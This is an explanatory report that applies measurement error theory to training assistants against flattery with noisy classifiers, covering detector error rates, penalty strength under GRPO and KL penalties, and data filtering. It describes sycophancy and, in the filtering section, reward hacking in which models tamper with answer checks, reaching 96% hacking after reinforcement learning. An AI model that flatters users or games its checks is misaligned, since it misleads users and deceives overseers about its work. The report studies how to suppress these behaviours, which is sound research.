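# What measurement error theory says about suppressing unwanted model traits with noisy labels

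## Noisy trait labels and the ways they enter training

Measurement error theory is the branch of statistics that studies how imperfectly recorded variables distort an analysis, and when an analyst can correct for the errors. The errors might come from a blood pressure reading on an unusual day, a diet recalled from memory, or a missed diagnosis. Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem when they try to remove traits such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because they cannot observe these traits directly. They use a detector, often another language model, and train against whatever it flags, so the detector's mistakes become part of the training signal.

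The running example is an assistant that flatters, for instance by calling a user's mediocre business plan brilliant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) lists "praise that exceeds the content's merits" as a subtype of sycophancy, and this report uses that phrase as its definition of flattery. The developer has a classifier that checks each reply for flattery.

### The trait, the flag and the gold label

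The trait, D, is 1 if a reply really flatters and 0 if it does not. The flag, W, is the classifier's yes-or-no output. Many detectors produce a continuous trait score, which the developer turns into a flag by picking a threshold. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for instance, a language model rated the flattery in 10,019 conversations on a scale from 1 to 9. Other detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input instead of its text.

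Developers test a detector by comparing it with a gold label, a trusted and expensive judgement that usually comes from people reading carefully. The gold label measures the trait better than the detector does, but it can still be wrong. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three annotators from a team of five labelled each of 300 replies. Annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time on average, while a language-model judge matched the majority verdict 81.5% of the time. One would expect this if single annotators make mistakes more often than the judge does. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives the arithmetic for a similar pattern. If a judge is right 93% of the time and each person 84%, with independent errors, the judge and a person agree about 79% of the time and two people only about 73%.

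Agreement also depends on what the annotators have to decide. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 1,909 sentences contained any praise, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) Agreement on severity can be much lower. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.21 between pairs of raters who scored sycophancy from 1 to 5.

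A second detector cannot replace the gold label either. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen cases on which two language-model judges had agreed. They overturned ten verdicts, and in all ten both judges had passed a sycophantic reply.

### Error rates from a two-by-two table

Suppose the developer collects gold labels for 1,000 replies and compares them with the flags. The numbers are invented, and we treat the gold labels as correct for now.

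| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flattering | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The true positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) is the share of flattering replies that the classifier flags, 160/200 = 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR, or one minus specificity) is the share of harmless replies that it flags, 80/800 = 0.10. Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR, 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags replies at random.

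Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and not from error. For a score equal to the truth plus independent noise,

reliability = Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)).

If two raters make independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their ratings equals the reliability of a single rating. The two annotators in *Sycophantic Praise* had a correlation of 0.78 on the intensity of praise, so on those assumptions one annotator's intensity score has a reliability of 0.78. For a yes-or-no flag, the same idea of explained variance gives

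reliability = J² × p(1 − p) / q(1 − q),

where p is the share of replies that flatter and q the share that the classifier flags. In the table p is 0.20 and q is 0.24, which makes the reliability 0.43.

If the TPR and FPR stay fixed, reliability falls as the trait becomes rare, but J does not change. For example, if flattery falls from 20% of replies to 5%, J stays at 0.70 but reliability drops to 0.20, because most flags are now on harmless replies. A suppression method that works will therefore make its own flags less reliable, even if the detector never changes.

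Real detectors of sycophancy can be weaker than the invented one. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that a judge had 83.3% precision, 80.65% recall (another word for TPR) and 78% accuracy against 50 human labels. Only one table fits those figures: 25 hits, 6 misses, 5 false alarms and 14 correct passes. The FPR is then 5/19, or 0.26, J is 0.54 and the reliability is 0.29. Because the FPR is based on just 19 harmless replies, it could plausibly lie anywhere from about 12% to 49%. The judge in *The Granularity Gap* raised no false alarms but missed 3 of 9 sycophantic replies, for a J of 0.67. Epidemiologists sometimes have to work with much weaker measures. *Evaluation of the Validity of Job Exposure Matrix for Psychosocial Factors* examines a tool that estimates a worker's exposures from their occupation. For high job demands among men, its sensitivity was 0.41 and its specificity 0.76, for a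 J of 0.17.

### Classical and Berkson error

Statisticians distinguish two ways in which a score can scatter around the truth, and Freedman (2021), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, sets them side by side:

- Classical error: score = truth + noise, with noise that is independent of the truth. A single blood pressure reading varies around the patient's average in this way. So, roughly, does one annotator's rating of how flattering a reply is.
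- Berkson error: truth = score + noise, with noise that is independent of the score. It arises when researchers assign every worker in a group the group's average exposure, since the workers' true exposures vary around that number. It also arises when the score comes from a prediction equation.

A classifier that outputs probabilities is a prediction equation. If it is well calibrated, 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 really are flattering, and the true values vary around the score. The developer in the example could turn flags into such probabilities by scoring each flagged reply 160/240 = 0.67 and each unflagged reply 40/760 = 0.05. These scores would have Berkson error, even though the detector is unchanged.

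Freedman shows that classical and Berkson error have opposite effects in a regression. The estimated effect shrinks if there is classical error in the supposed cause or Berkson error in the outcome, while the other two combinations do not bias it. Freedman's example of Berkson error in an outcome is dietary potassium density predicted from a questionnaire. By an unbiased measure, women with postgraduate education exceeded women with a high school education by 220 mg per 1,000 kcal, but the predicted values put the gap at 66 mg.

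The flattery developer can fall into the same trap. Say training halves the true rate of flattery, from 20% to 10%, while TPR and FPR stay put. The average of the calibrated probabilities falls only from 20% to 15.7%. The apparent drop is the true drop times the reliability, 0.43. (This is an illustrative calculation and assumes that the developer keeps the old calibration.)

### Random, systematic and differential error

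Here, an error is random if it depends only on the true trait status. The classifier misses one flattering reply in five, and the wording, topic and language of a reply don't help predict whether it will be missed. Epidemiologists call such error nondifferential. Random errors often don't cancel out given enough data, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise without reducing the bias the errors cause. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that they do cancel out first among five myths about measurement error.

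A systematic error depends on some other property of the output. The classifier might miss most flattery in German, or flag any reply that contains the word "excellent", including a reply about excellent conductors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, draw the line in the same place, and for a practical reason: a model in training can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one. (Usage varies. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* applies "systematic" to any error that would survive in an infinitely large study.)

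Error is differential when its rate differs between the groups or conditions being compared. Suppose training leaves the amount of flattery at 20% but changes its style, and the classifier's TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The share of flagged replies then drops from 24% to 18%. A developer who watched only the flags would report a 25% reduction in flattery, although the amount had not changed. Systematic error becomes differential whenever the property that causes it is more common in one group than in another. A classifier that misses flattery in German is unevenly accurate within a single population, but it will give misleading comparisons between German and English users.

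Thresholds can produce differential error without any blind spot. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that cutting a continuous measurement into categories can do this even when the noise in the measurement is nondifferential. In the flattery case, the classifier almost always catches gushing replies, which lie far above the threshold, but often misses mild flattery, which lies close to it. If training makes the flattery milder without ending it, the TPR falls.

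### Which variable the flag stands in for

The same detector's errors distort an analysis in different ways depending on the trait's role in it. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences" and an asterisk marks the recorded version of a variable.

| Flattery is the | Diagram | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| outcome | A → Y → Y* | Does a new system prompt (A) reduce flattery (Y)? |
| cause | A* ← A → Y | Does flattery (A) raise user ratings (Y)? |
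| confounder | A ← L → Y, A → Y, L → L* | Do longer replies (A) raise ratings (Y), given that flattery (L) lengthens replies and also pleases users? |

A confounder, as in the last row, influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them. The teaching notebook *Measurement Error* has a simulation for each row.

With a noisy outcome and a true effect of 2.0, the estimate was 2.00, although its standard error roughly doubled. When the noise depended on the treatment, the estimate rose to 2.96. Classical noise in an outcome is fairly harmless, but a flag cannot have purely classical error. It can only err downwards on a flattering reply and upwards on a harmless one, so its error depends on the truth. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove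 that regression on a proxy outcome recovers the right coefficients if the error is uncorrelated with both the predictors and the true outcome. Flags violate the second condition. The chance of a flag is FPR + J × D, so when flattery falls from 20% to 10%, flags fall from 24% to 17%. That is a drop of seven points instead of ten, or J times the real change. This shrinkage is called attenuation, and it also affects a penalty built on flags.

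The notebook's estimate fell from 3.09 to 2.39 when the noisy variable was the cause, measured with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.91. In the flattery example, the shrinkage factor for a mismeasured cause is the difference between the two calibrated probabilities, 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.61, rather than J. The same detector therefore has two shrinkage factors, and the analyst needs to know which applies.

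Noisy measurement of a confounder is especially risky because it can bias the estimated effect in either direction. In the simulation, the true effect was 1.5. The estimate was 3.66 without adjustment, 2.84 after adjusting for a noisy proxy of the confounder, and 1.49 after adjusting for the confounder itself. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, explains why more data will not remove the bias left after adjusting for a proxy, which is called residual confounding. The confounding runs along the path A ← L → Y, and holding the noisy label L* fixed leaves that path open because replies with the same flag still differ in how much they flatter.

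Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, describes one exception. Doctors decide on HIV treatment from a patient's measured cell count, and the true severity of the disease influences treatment only through that measurement. Adjusting for the measurement is therefore enough, however noisy it is. The same holds for a training pipeline in which flattery affects how an example is treated only through the flag.

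### Where a flag enters training

A language model in training is a policy, a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy produces replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and an update makes high-reward replies more likely. The reward usually comes from a reward model, which developers fit to preference labels, records of which of two replies a rater liked better. A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. Shapira and colleagues write the whole objective as

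average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where a larger β means harder optimisation. They also show how flattery can grow in such a system without anyone asking for it. If raters like being agreed with, agreeable replies are over-represented among those with high reward, and optimisation makes them more common. Their experiments found such reward gaps to be common.

A flag, or the score behind it, can enter this process at five points.

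- As a penalty in the reward. The developer subtracts some multiple of the trait score from each reply's reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) did this with a probe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.
- As a filter on data. Flagged examples never reach the model, and neither do the harmless ones among them, while the misses stay in. OpenAI uses safety classifiers in this way against explicit and other harmful material.
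- As a rule for preference labels. Of two replies, the unflagged one counts as the better. Given one flattering and one plain reply, the example classifier ranks them correctly 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and the wrong way round 2% of the time, if its errors on the two are independent. In the remaining 26% the flags are equal and settle nothing.
- As an adjustment inside a reward model. Here the developer wants the model to stop preferring a reply because it flatters, while still crediting whatever else is good about it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this a constraint on reliance, as opposed to expression: a reward model may register that a reply agrees with the user, but should not favour it on that account. Flattery is now a confounder, with all the trouble that brings.
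- As an evaluation afterwards. OpenAI reported that its offline sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, and that in early tests on live traffic the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Flattery is the outcome in such a comparison. The main worry is differential error, because training has just changed the very replies that the detector has to judge.

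### A warning about polarity

Much of the best evidence on faulty training signals comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program checks whether an answer is right. In that literature, "positive" means that the answer gets the reward. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as an incorrect response that the checker rewards, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same convention. For a trait detector, "positive" means that the trait is present. If every unflagged reply in the running example earns a reward of 1 and every flagged reply earns 0, the detector's false negatives are false positives in the reinforcement learning sense, and vice versa.

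| What happens | Name in trait detection | Name in work on noisy rewards | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering reply escapes the flag and earns the reward | false negative | false positive | 0.20 |
| A plain reply gets a flag and loses the reward | false positive | false negative | 0.10 |

Swapping which class counts as positive leaves Youden's J at 0.70, because J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. But the swap turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so claims about either kind of error have to be translated. Gupta and Joshi report from experiments on code generation that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. The equivalent claim for a flattery detector is that missed flattery does more harm than false alarms. A developer who applied the original claim without translating it would tune the threshold in the wrong direction.

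## Random errors weaken a penalty

The best-known effect of random measurement error is that it flattens a regression slope. The slope says how much an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one unit, and it equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the predictor. Noise that has nothing to do with the truth or the outcome leaves the covariance alone but adds to the variance, so the slope shrinks by the reliability of the measurement:

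estimated slope = true slope × reliability.

Suppose one extra unit of flattery raises user ratings by 1 point, and the developer measures flattery with a single annotator whose scores have a reliability of 0.78, as in *Sycophantic Praise*. The regression will estimate the rise at 0.78 points, however many replies the developer collects. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, note that social scientists would consider even a reliability of 0.90 impressively high. They also warn that the case with one predictor can give analysts a false sense of security, because it suggests that measurement error only weakens apparent relationships. With two correlated predictors, error in one can create an apparent effect of the other, which is a more serious problem than attenuation.

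A yes-or-no flag has the two shrinkage factors described earlier. When the flag is the outcome, the factor is J, which is 0.70 for the example classifier however common flattery is. When the flag is the supposed cause, the factor is

J × p(1 − p) / q(1 − q),

where p is again the share of replies that flatter and q the share that the classifier flags. This does depend on how common flattery is: it falls from 0.61 when 20% of replies flatter to 0.28 when 5% do.

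### From a slope to a penalty

J is the factor that matters for a penalty, because the flag responds to the reply. If the errors are random, the expected flag is FPR + J × D, as before. If the developer subtracts k from the reward of every flagged reply, plain replies lose 0.10k on average and flattering ones lose 0.80k. Since both kinds lose at least 0.10k on average, only the 0.70k difference gives the policy a reason to prefer plain replies. A penalty of size k therefore acts like a penalty of size kJ from a perfect detector.

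*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for noisy rewards in general. It studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Subtracting the average removes the constant, so the expected update is exactly J times as large as it would be with correct rewards.

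Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and this changes the factor to

J × SD(true reward) / SD(noisy reward).

When the flag is the whole reward, this factor is the correlation between flag and trait, which equals the square root of the reliability. Applying El Mansouri and colleagues' formula to the example classifier's invented error rates gives a factor of 0.66 when 20% of replies flatter, 0.45 at 5% and 0.23 at 1%. The penalty on the remaining flattery therefore weakens as flattery becomes rarer.

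### When the trait earns reward

So far, nothing in the reward has favoured flattery. But raters often like being agreed with, so suppose the rest of the reward gives a flattering reply b more than a plain one. After the penalty, a flattering reply is better off by b − kJ. Training suppresses flattery only if this is negative, which means that

J > b/k.

If b = 1 and k = 2, a developer who trusted the flags would think the penalty was twice the size of the bonus. With a perfect detector it would be, and flattery would lower the policy's net reward by 1 point. With the example classifier, flattery lowers it by 0.4. With a detector whose J is 0.4, flattery still raises it by 0.2, so training keeps encouraging flattery despite the penalty.

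Developers may not know whether their judge's J is above the threshold. The judge in *PersistBench* had an estimated J of 0.54, just above the 0.5 required here, but given the uncertainty about its FPR alone, J could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.69. A validation set of 50 replies is too small to show whether such a penalty would reduce flattery or only slow its growth.

The obvious remedy is a larger k. Doubling it to 4 lowers the threshold to 0.25, and dividing the flag-based reward by J has much the same effect, as the discussion of corrections explains. If errors are random, false flags don't steer the policy in any particular direction, but they make individual updates noisier in proportion to k, so a heavy penalty based on a weak detector needs more samples to work.

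### How much flattery remains under a KL penalty

The threshold gives the direction of training but not where it ends. That depends on the KL penalty. Let β be the weight on this penalty, so that a larger β means gentler optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of this quantity.) The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each reply by exp(expected reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the corresponding update for GRPO. If flattering and plain replies differ in expected reward only by b − kJ, it follows that

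odds of flattery = reference odds × exp((b − kJ)/β).

The FPR has dropped out, because it lowers the expected reward of every reply equally.

The table gives an example calculation with a reference rate of 20%, k = 2 and β = 0.5. It assumes that errors are random, error rates stay fixed, and training runs until it finds the best policy.

| J | Effective penalty, kJ | Final flattery if it earns b = 1 | Final flattery if it earns nothing |
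|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 65% | 20% |

For example, if J = 0.6 and b = 1, the exponent is (1 − 1.2)/0.5 = −0.4. The odds of flattery fall from the reference value of 0.25 to 0.17, a rate of 14%. A perfect detector would reduce the rate to 3%. Because J is in an exponent, a seemingly moderate loss of accuracy makes the final odds about five times higher.

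In the row for J = 0.4, flattery rises from 20% before training to 27% after, but without the penalty it would have reached 65%. A developer who compared the model before and after training would conclude that the penalty had backfired, while one who compared training runs with and without the penalty would conclude that it worked well. Both comparisons are correct, so the developer needs to be clear about which one a reported reduction refers to.

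Optimising harder makes the threshold matter more. If β drops from 0.5 to 0.1, flattery falls to about 3% with a detector at J = 0.6 but rises to 65% with one at J = 0.4.

J can also cross the threshold during training. In the earlier example of differential error, the change in the style of flattery lowers J from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises the level at which flattery settles from 10% to 27%.

The formula also relies on each error being a fresh draw, so it does not cover systematic errors.

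### When noise only changes the speed

The conclusion of *Rate or Fate?* seems more comforting. In its analysis, any detector with J above zero eventually removes all bad outputs, and noise mainly determines how long this takes. The derivation is about answers to a programming problem, but we can read "bad answer" as "flattering reply" and "rewarded" as "not flagged".

Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to some prompt.

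1. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, meaning its distance from the average in standard deviations. The expected advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward.
2. The update shifts the log-odds of a bad answer in proportion to this gap and to p(1 − p). The second factor is there because the method learns by comparison, and there is little to compare when almost all answers are good or almost all are bad.
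3. Converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p).

Putting these together,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, because the checker rewards bad answers more often than good ones, p rises towards 1. The one exception is a prompt to which the model never gives a good answer, since training then has nothing to reinforce.

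As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. This is approximate because σ also depends on the noise. Based on the correlation factor above, the example classifier would slow training by a factor of 1.5 when 20% of replies contain flattery and by a factor of more than 4 when 1% do.

False alarms make the last bad outputs especially slow to disappear. Late in training, nearly all replies are plain, and the false flags on them create background noise that never fades. The remaining share of bad outputs then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps. Without false alarms, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t², and the same reduction takes only about three times as many.

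If the model is extended to allow many kinds of good and bad answers, bad answers disappear more slowly when their probability is spread over many kinds than when it is concentrated in one. Training itself tends to spread the probability more evenly across the bad kinds as it reduces their total. On this account, training would take longer to remove flattery from a language model that flatters in fifty ways than from one that flatters in only one.

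### The code-generation experiments

The paper tests these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. The experimenters checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. They used 10,239 training problems, sampled eight programs per problem and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

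| J | Bad answers rewarded | Good answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, and the size roughly matches too. At J = 0.7 the model made 73% of the gain it made with perfect rewards, and at J = 0.3 it made 40% or 23%, depending on the type of error. The experiments don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because they stopped after two passes through the data. The paper describes the curves as consistent with a common endpoint but leaves the question open.

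The claim that rewarding bad answers does more harm than rejecting good ones comes from the two rows with J = 0.3, and Gupta and Joshi repeat it in their survey. The two rows differ by 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems. *Rate or Fate?* links this difference to the late phase of training, where rejecting no good answers gives the faster 1/t² decline, but that argument favours the setting that did worse.

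The early phase offers a better explanation. At the start, about 87% of the model's programs were wrong. If the checker rewards 70% of those at random, most rewards go to wrong programs. If it rejects 70% of the correct programs, rewards are rare but go only to correct ones. The formula's speed term, J/σ, is 2.3 times larger in the second case.

This matters for trait suppression, where the proportions are usually the other way round. In the flattery example, only 20% of replies are bad. By the same formula, training is 1.8 times as fast with a detector that misses 70% of flattery and raises no false alarms as with one that catches all flattery but flags 70% of plain replies. The two speeds are equal when half of all outputs are bad. (This calculation treats all prompts alike and assumes that the flag is the whole reward and that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.) Missed flattery therefore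 slows training more than false alarms, as in the code result, only if the model flatters most of the time. For a rarer trait, the formula predicts that false alarms slow training more. The code experiments didn't test this, and a developer should not choose a threshold based on them.

### Why noise changes the endpoint in other cases

*Rate or Fate?* and the KL calculation above seem to disagree about whether noise affects the final level of a trait because only the KL calculation includes something that opposes the penalty on the trait. The main analysis in *Rate or Fate?* has no KL penalty and no bonus for bad answers, so even a weak penalty on the trait eventually removes it, as long as it pushes in the right direction. When there is an opposing force, training settles where the two balance, and a weaker penalty leaves more of the trait in place.

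A KL penalty is one such force. When *Rate or Fate?* adds one to its equation, the probability of a bad answer settles at a single value between 0 and 1 instead of running to either extreme. That value is below the reference rate if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty of fixed strength, noisy rewards lead to strictly lower final accuracy than correct ones, however long training lasts. The last column of the earlier table shows the size of the effect when flattery earns nothing. The final rate is below 20% for every detector with a positive J, but it is ten times higher at J = 0.4 than at J = 1.

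A bonus for the trait is a more serious obstacle because it raises the threshold that J must exceed from 0 to b/k. Below that threshold, more training makes things worse. This holds even if the developer removes the KL penalty. As β approaches zero, flattery disappears if J is above b/k and takes over completely if J is below it. The theorem that any informative detector is sufficient is the special case b = 0, but b is often positive for flattery.

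A limited training budget can also turn a delay into a loss, because the developer stops before the slower run has caught up. In practice the causes are hard to tell apart. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training small models on mathematics, with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined steadily as J fell, which fits both explanations. Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% with correct rewards, 69.4% at J = 0.7, 62.2% at J = 0.3 and 48.4% at J = 0.1.

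Models also differed far more than a formula based on J alone would predict. On MATH, a harder benchmark, noise with J = 0.3 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27.4 points. Some of this difference may come from the training set-up, which left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can move the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

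### How much noise training runs have tolerated

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) provides the most striking evidence that training can tolerate random errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them. With 40% of problems reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. There was no KL penalty, and in that setting theory predicts little effect beyond a delay. However, a developer who has no gold labels during training can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may not stop at the best moment.

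Other models did much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of questions reversed. J was still positive, at 0.4, so the model should have learned more slowly instead of collapsing. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reasoning ability, since the model also did poorly with correct rewards.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit whole groups of answers or single ones. Lv and colleagues reversed all four of the model's answers to a question together, and argued that reversing answers separately would do less harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the opposite in code generation. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

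A likely reason is that flipping every label in a group can reverse a difference between answers but can't create one, so the policy still learns nothing from a group of equally good answers. Errors made separately on each answer can create differences. In the flattery example, a group of eight plain replies has a 57% chance of containing at least one false flag, and the policy is then updated on noise alone. A classifier that judges replies one at a time will usually make these more harmful, separate errors, unless it tends to misjudge all replies to a given prompt together.

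There is less evidence outside mathematics. Lv and colleagues also trained a model on open-ended requests, using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate at telling more helpful responses from less helpful ones. If the two kinds of error were equally common, these accuracies would correspond to J = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the model trained with the 85% reward model had a net win rate only 4 points higher than the one trained with the 75% reward model, but 25 points higher than the one trained with the 65% reward model. Noise may not fully explain these differences, because the least accurate reward model also gave scores that clustered around the midpoint. If a flattery score clustered in the same way, it would differ less between flattering and plain replies, which would weaken the penalty further.

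The mathematics results also may not measure tolerance to noise at all. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking the answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which completely random rewards, for which J is zero, improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

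Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the model's results. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another is that training brings out habits the model already had. The gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families, yet 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

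If a model improves under almost any reward, its success with 40% of rewards reversed is weak evidence of how much it learned from the other 60%. Flattery may be harder to suppress. Where raters prefer flattering replies, the rest of the reward gives flattery a bonus, and with a detector of J = 0.2, the penalty would have to be more than five times that bonus just to stop flattery from growing.

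## Dropping or reframing flagged examples

A developer can leave flagged replies out of training instead of penalising them. The model then learns the trait only from examples the detector missed, so the first step is to work out how many it missed.

### How much of the trait a filter leaves behind

Let π be the share of examples that have the trait before filtering. Of all the examples, the filter keeps a share π(1 − TPR) that have the trait and a share (1 − π)(1 − FPR) that don't. The trait's share of the remaining data is therefore

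π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)].

Suppose 10% of the replies in a dataset flatter, and the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If the developer drops every flagged reply, 10 flattering and 855 plain replies remain out of 1,000. Flattering replies now make up 1.2% of the data, and the developer has lost 5% of the plain ones.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

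This ratio depends on more than J, unlike the strength of a penalty. A detector that misses 30% of flattery and raises no false alarms has the same J as one that catches all flattery but flags 30% of plain replies. In this dataset, filtering with the first would leave data that is 3.2% flattery, while filtering with the second would remove all the flattery along with 30% of the plain replies. A developer with plenty of data should therefore set a low threshold for a filter and accept the false alarms.

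Filtering twice helps only if the second pass catches what the first one missed. Rerunning the same deterministic classifier removes nothing more, because every remaining reply has already passed it. The table shows what a second detector with the same error rates would achieve, assuming its false alarms are independent of the first detector's.

| Second pass | Flattery left | Plain replies lost |
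|---|---|---|
| None, or the same classifier again | 1.2% | 5% |
| A detector that catches half of the first one's misses | 0.6% | 10% |
| A detector with fully independent errors | 0.12% | 10% |

Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, and the two judges described earlier sometimes passed the same sycophantic reply. Before relying on a second filter, a developer should hand-label a sample of the replies that passed the first and measure the second filter's TPR on that sample alone.

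### What a small remainder can do

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues found that unwanted examples can have large effects later in training even when they make up only 1.2% of the data left after filtering. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles, each with a program that checked the answer. Occasionally the model tampered with the check or changed the puzzle. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. The filter had a TPR of zero for successful hacks, since a hack succeeds by passing the check.

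They then fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered solutions. The models still hardly ever hacked, but after reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, it had not learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Removing every hack from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout and gave the highest rate of correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after training on the contaminated data.

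A partial filter helped some models more than others. With the dataset fixed at 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B settled at about 19% hacking when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at around 50% when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, though it took longer when the data contained fewer hacks.

The leftover examples did so much damage because the next stage of training rewarded what they demonstrated. The same could happen with flattery if raters prefer it. But most assistants already flatter sometimes, so a few leftover examples probably do less to introduce flattery than they did to introduce hacking, which these models rarely attempted on their own.

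### Why dropping an output is weaker than penalising it

In reinforcement learning, a developer can drop a flagged reply just after the policy produces it, which researchers call screening. A penalty lowers the average reward for flattery by kJ, but a dropped reply gives the policy no signal, and a flattering reply that isn't flagged still receives its bonus b.

The effect on the policy depends on the baseline, the average that the algorithm compares each reward to. We assume here random errors, large groups, no KL penalty, and a baseline equal to the average reward of the remaining replies.

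1. Let s be the flattering share of the remaining replies, as given by the filtering formula. The baseline is then sb above the reward of a plain reply.
2. The remaining flattering replies have an advantage of (1 − s)b, and the plain ones have an advantage of −sb. If b is positive, the update makes flattering replies more likely and plain ones less likely.
3. Weighting both effects by how often each kind of reply occurs, the push on the log-odds of flattery is

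p(1 − p) × b × (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)/(1 − q),

with p and q as defined earlier. Without a detector the push would be p(1 − p) × b. The extra factor is never negative, so screening can slow the growth of a rewarded trait but can't reverse it. If there is a KL penalty, flattery still settles above its reference rate.

The table applies this to the example classifier from earlier sections (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.10), assuming 20% of replies are flattering and b = 1. It gives the push as a multiple of p(1 − p).

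| Treatment of flagged replies | Push towards flattery |
|---|---|
| None | +1.00 |
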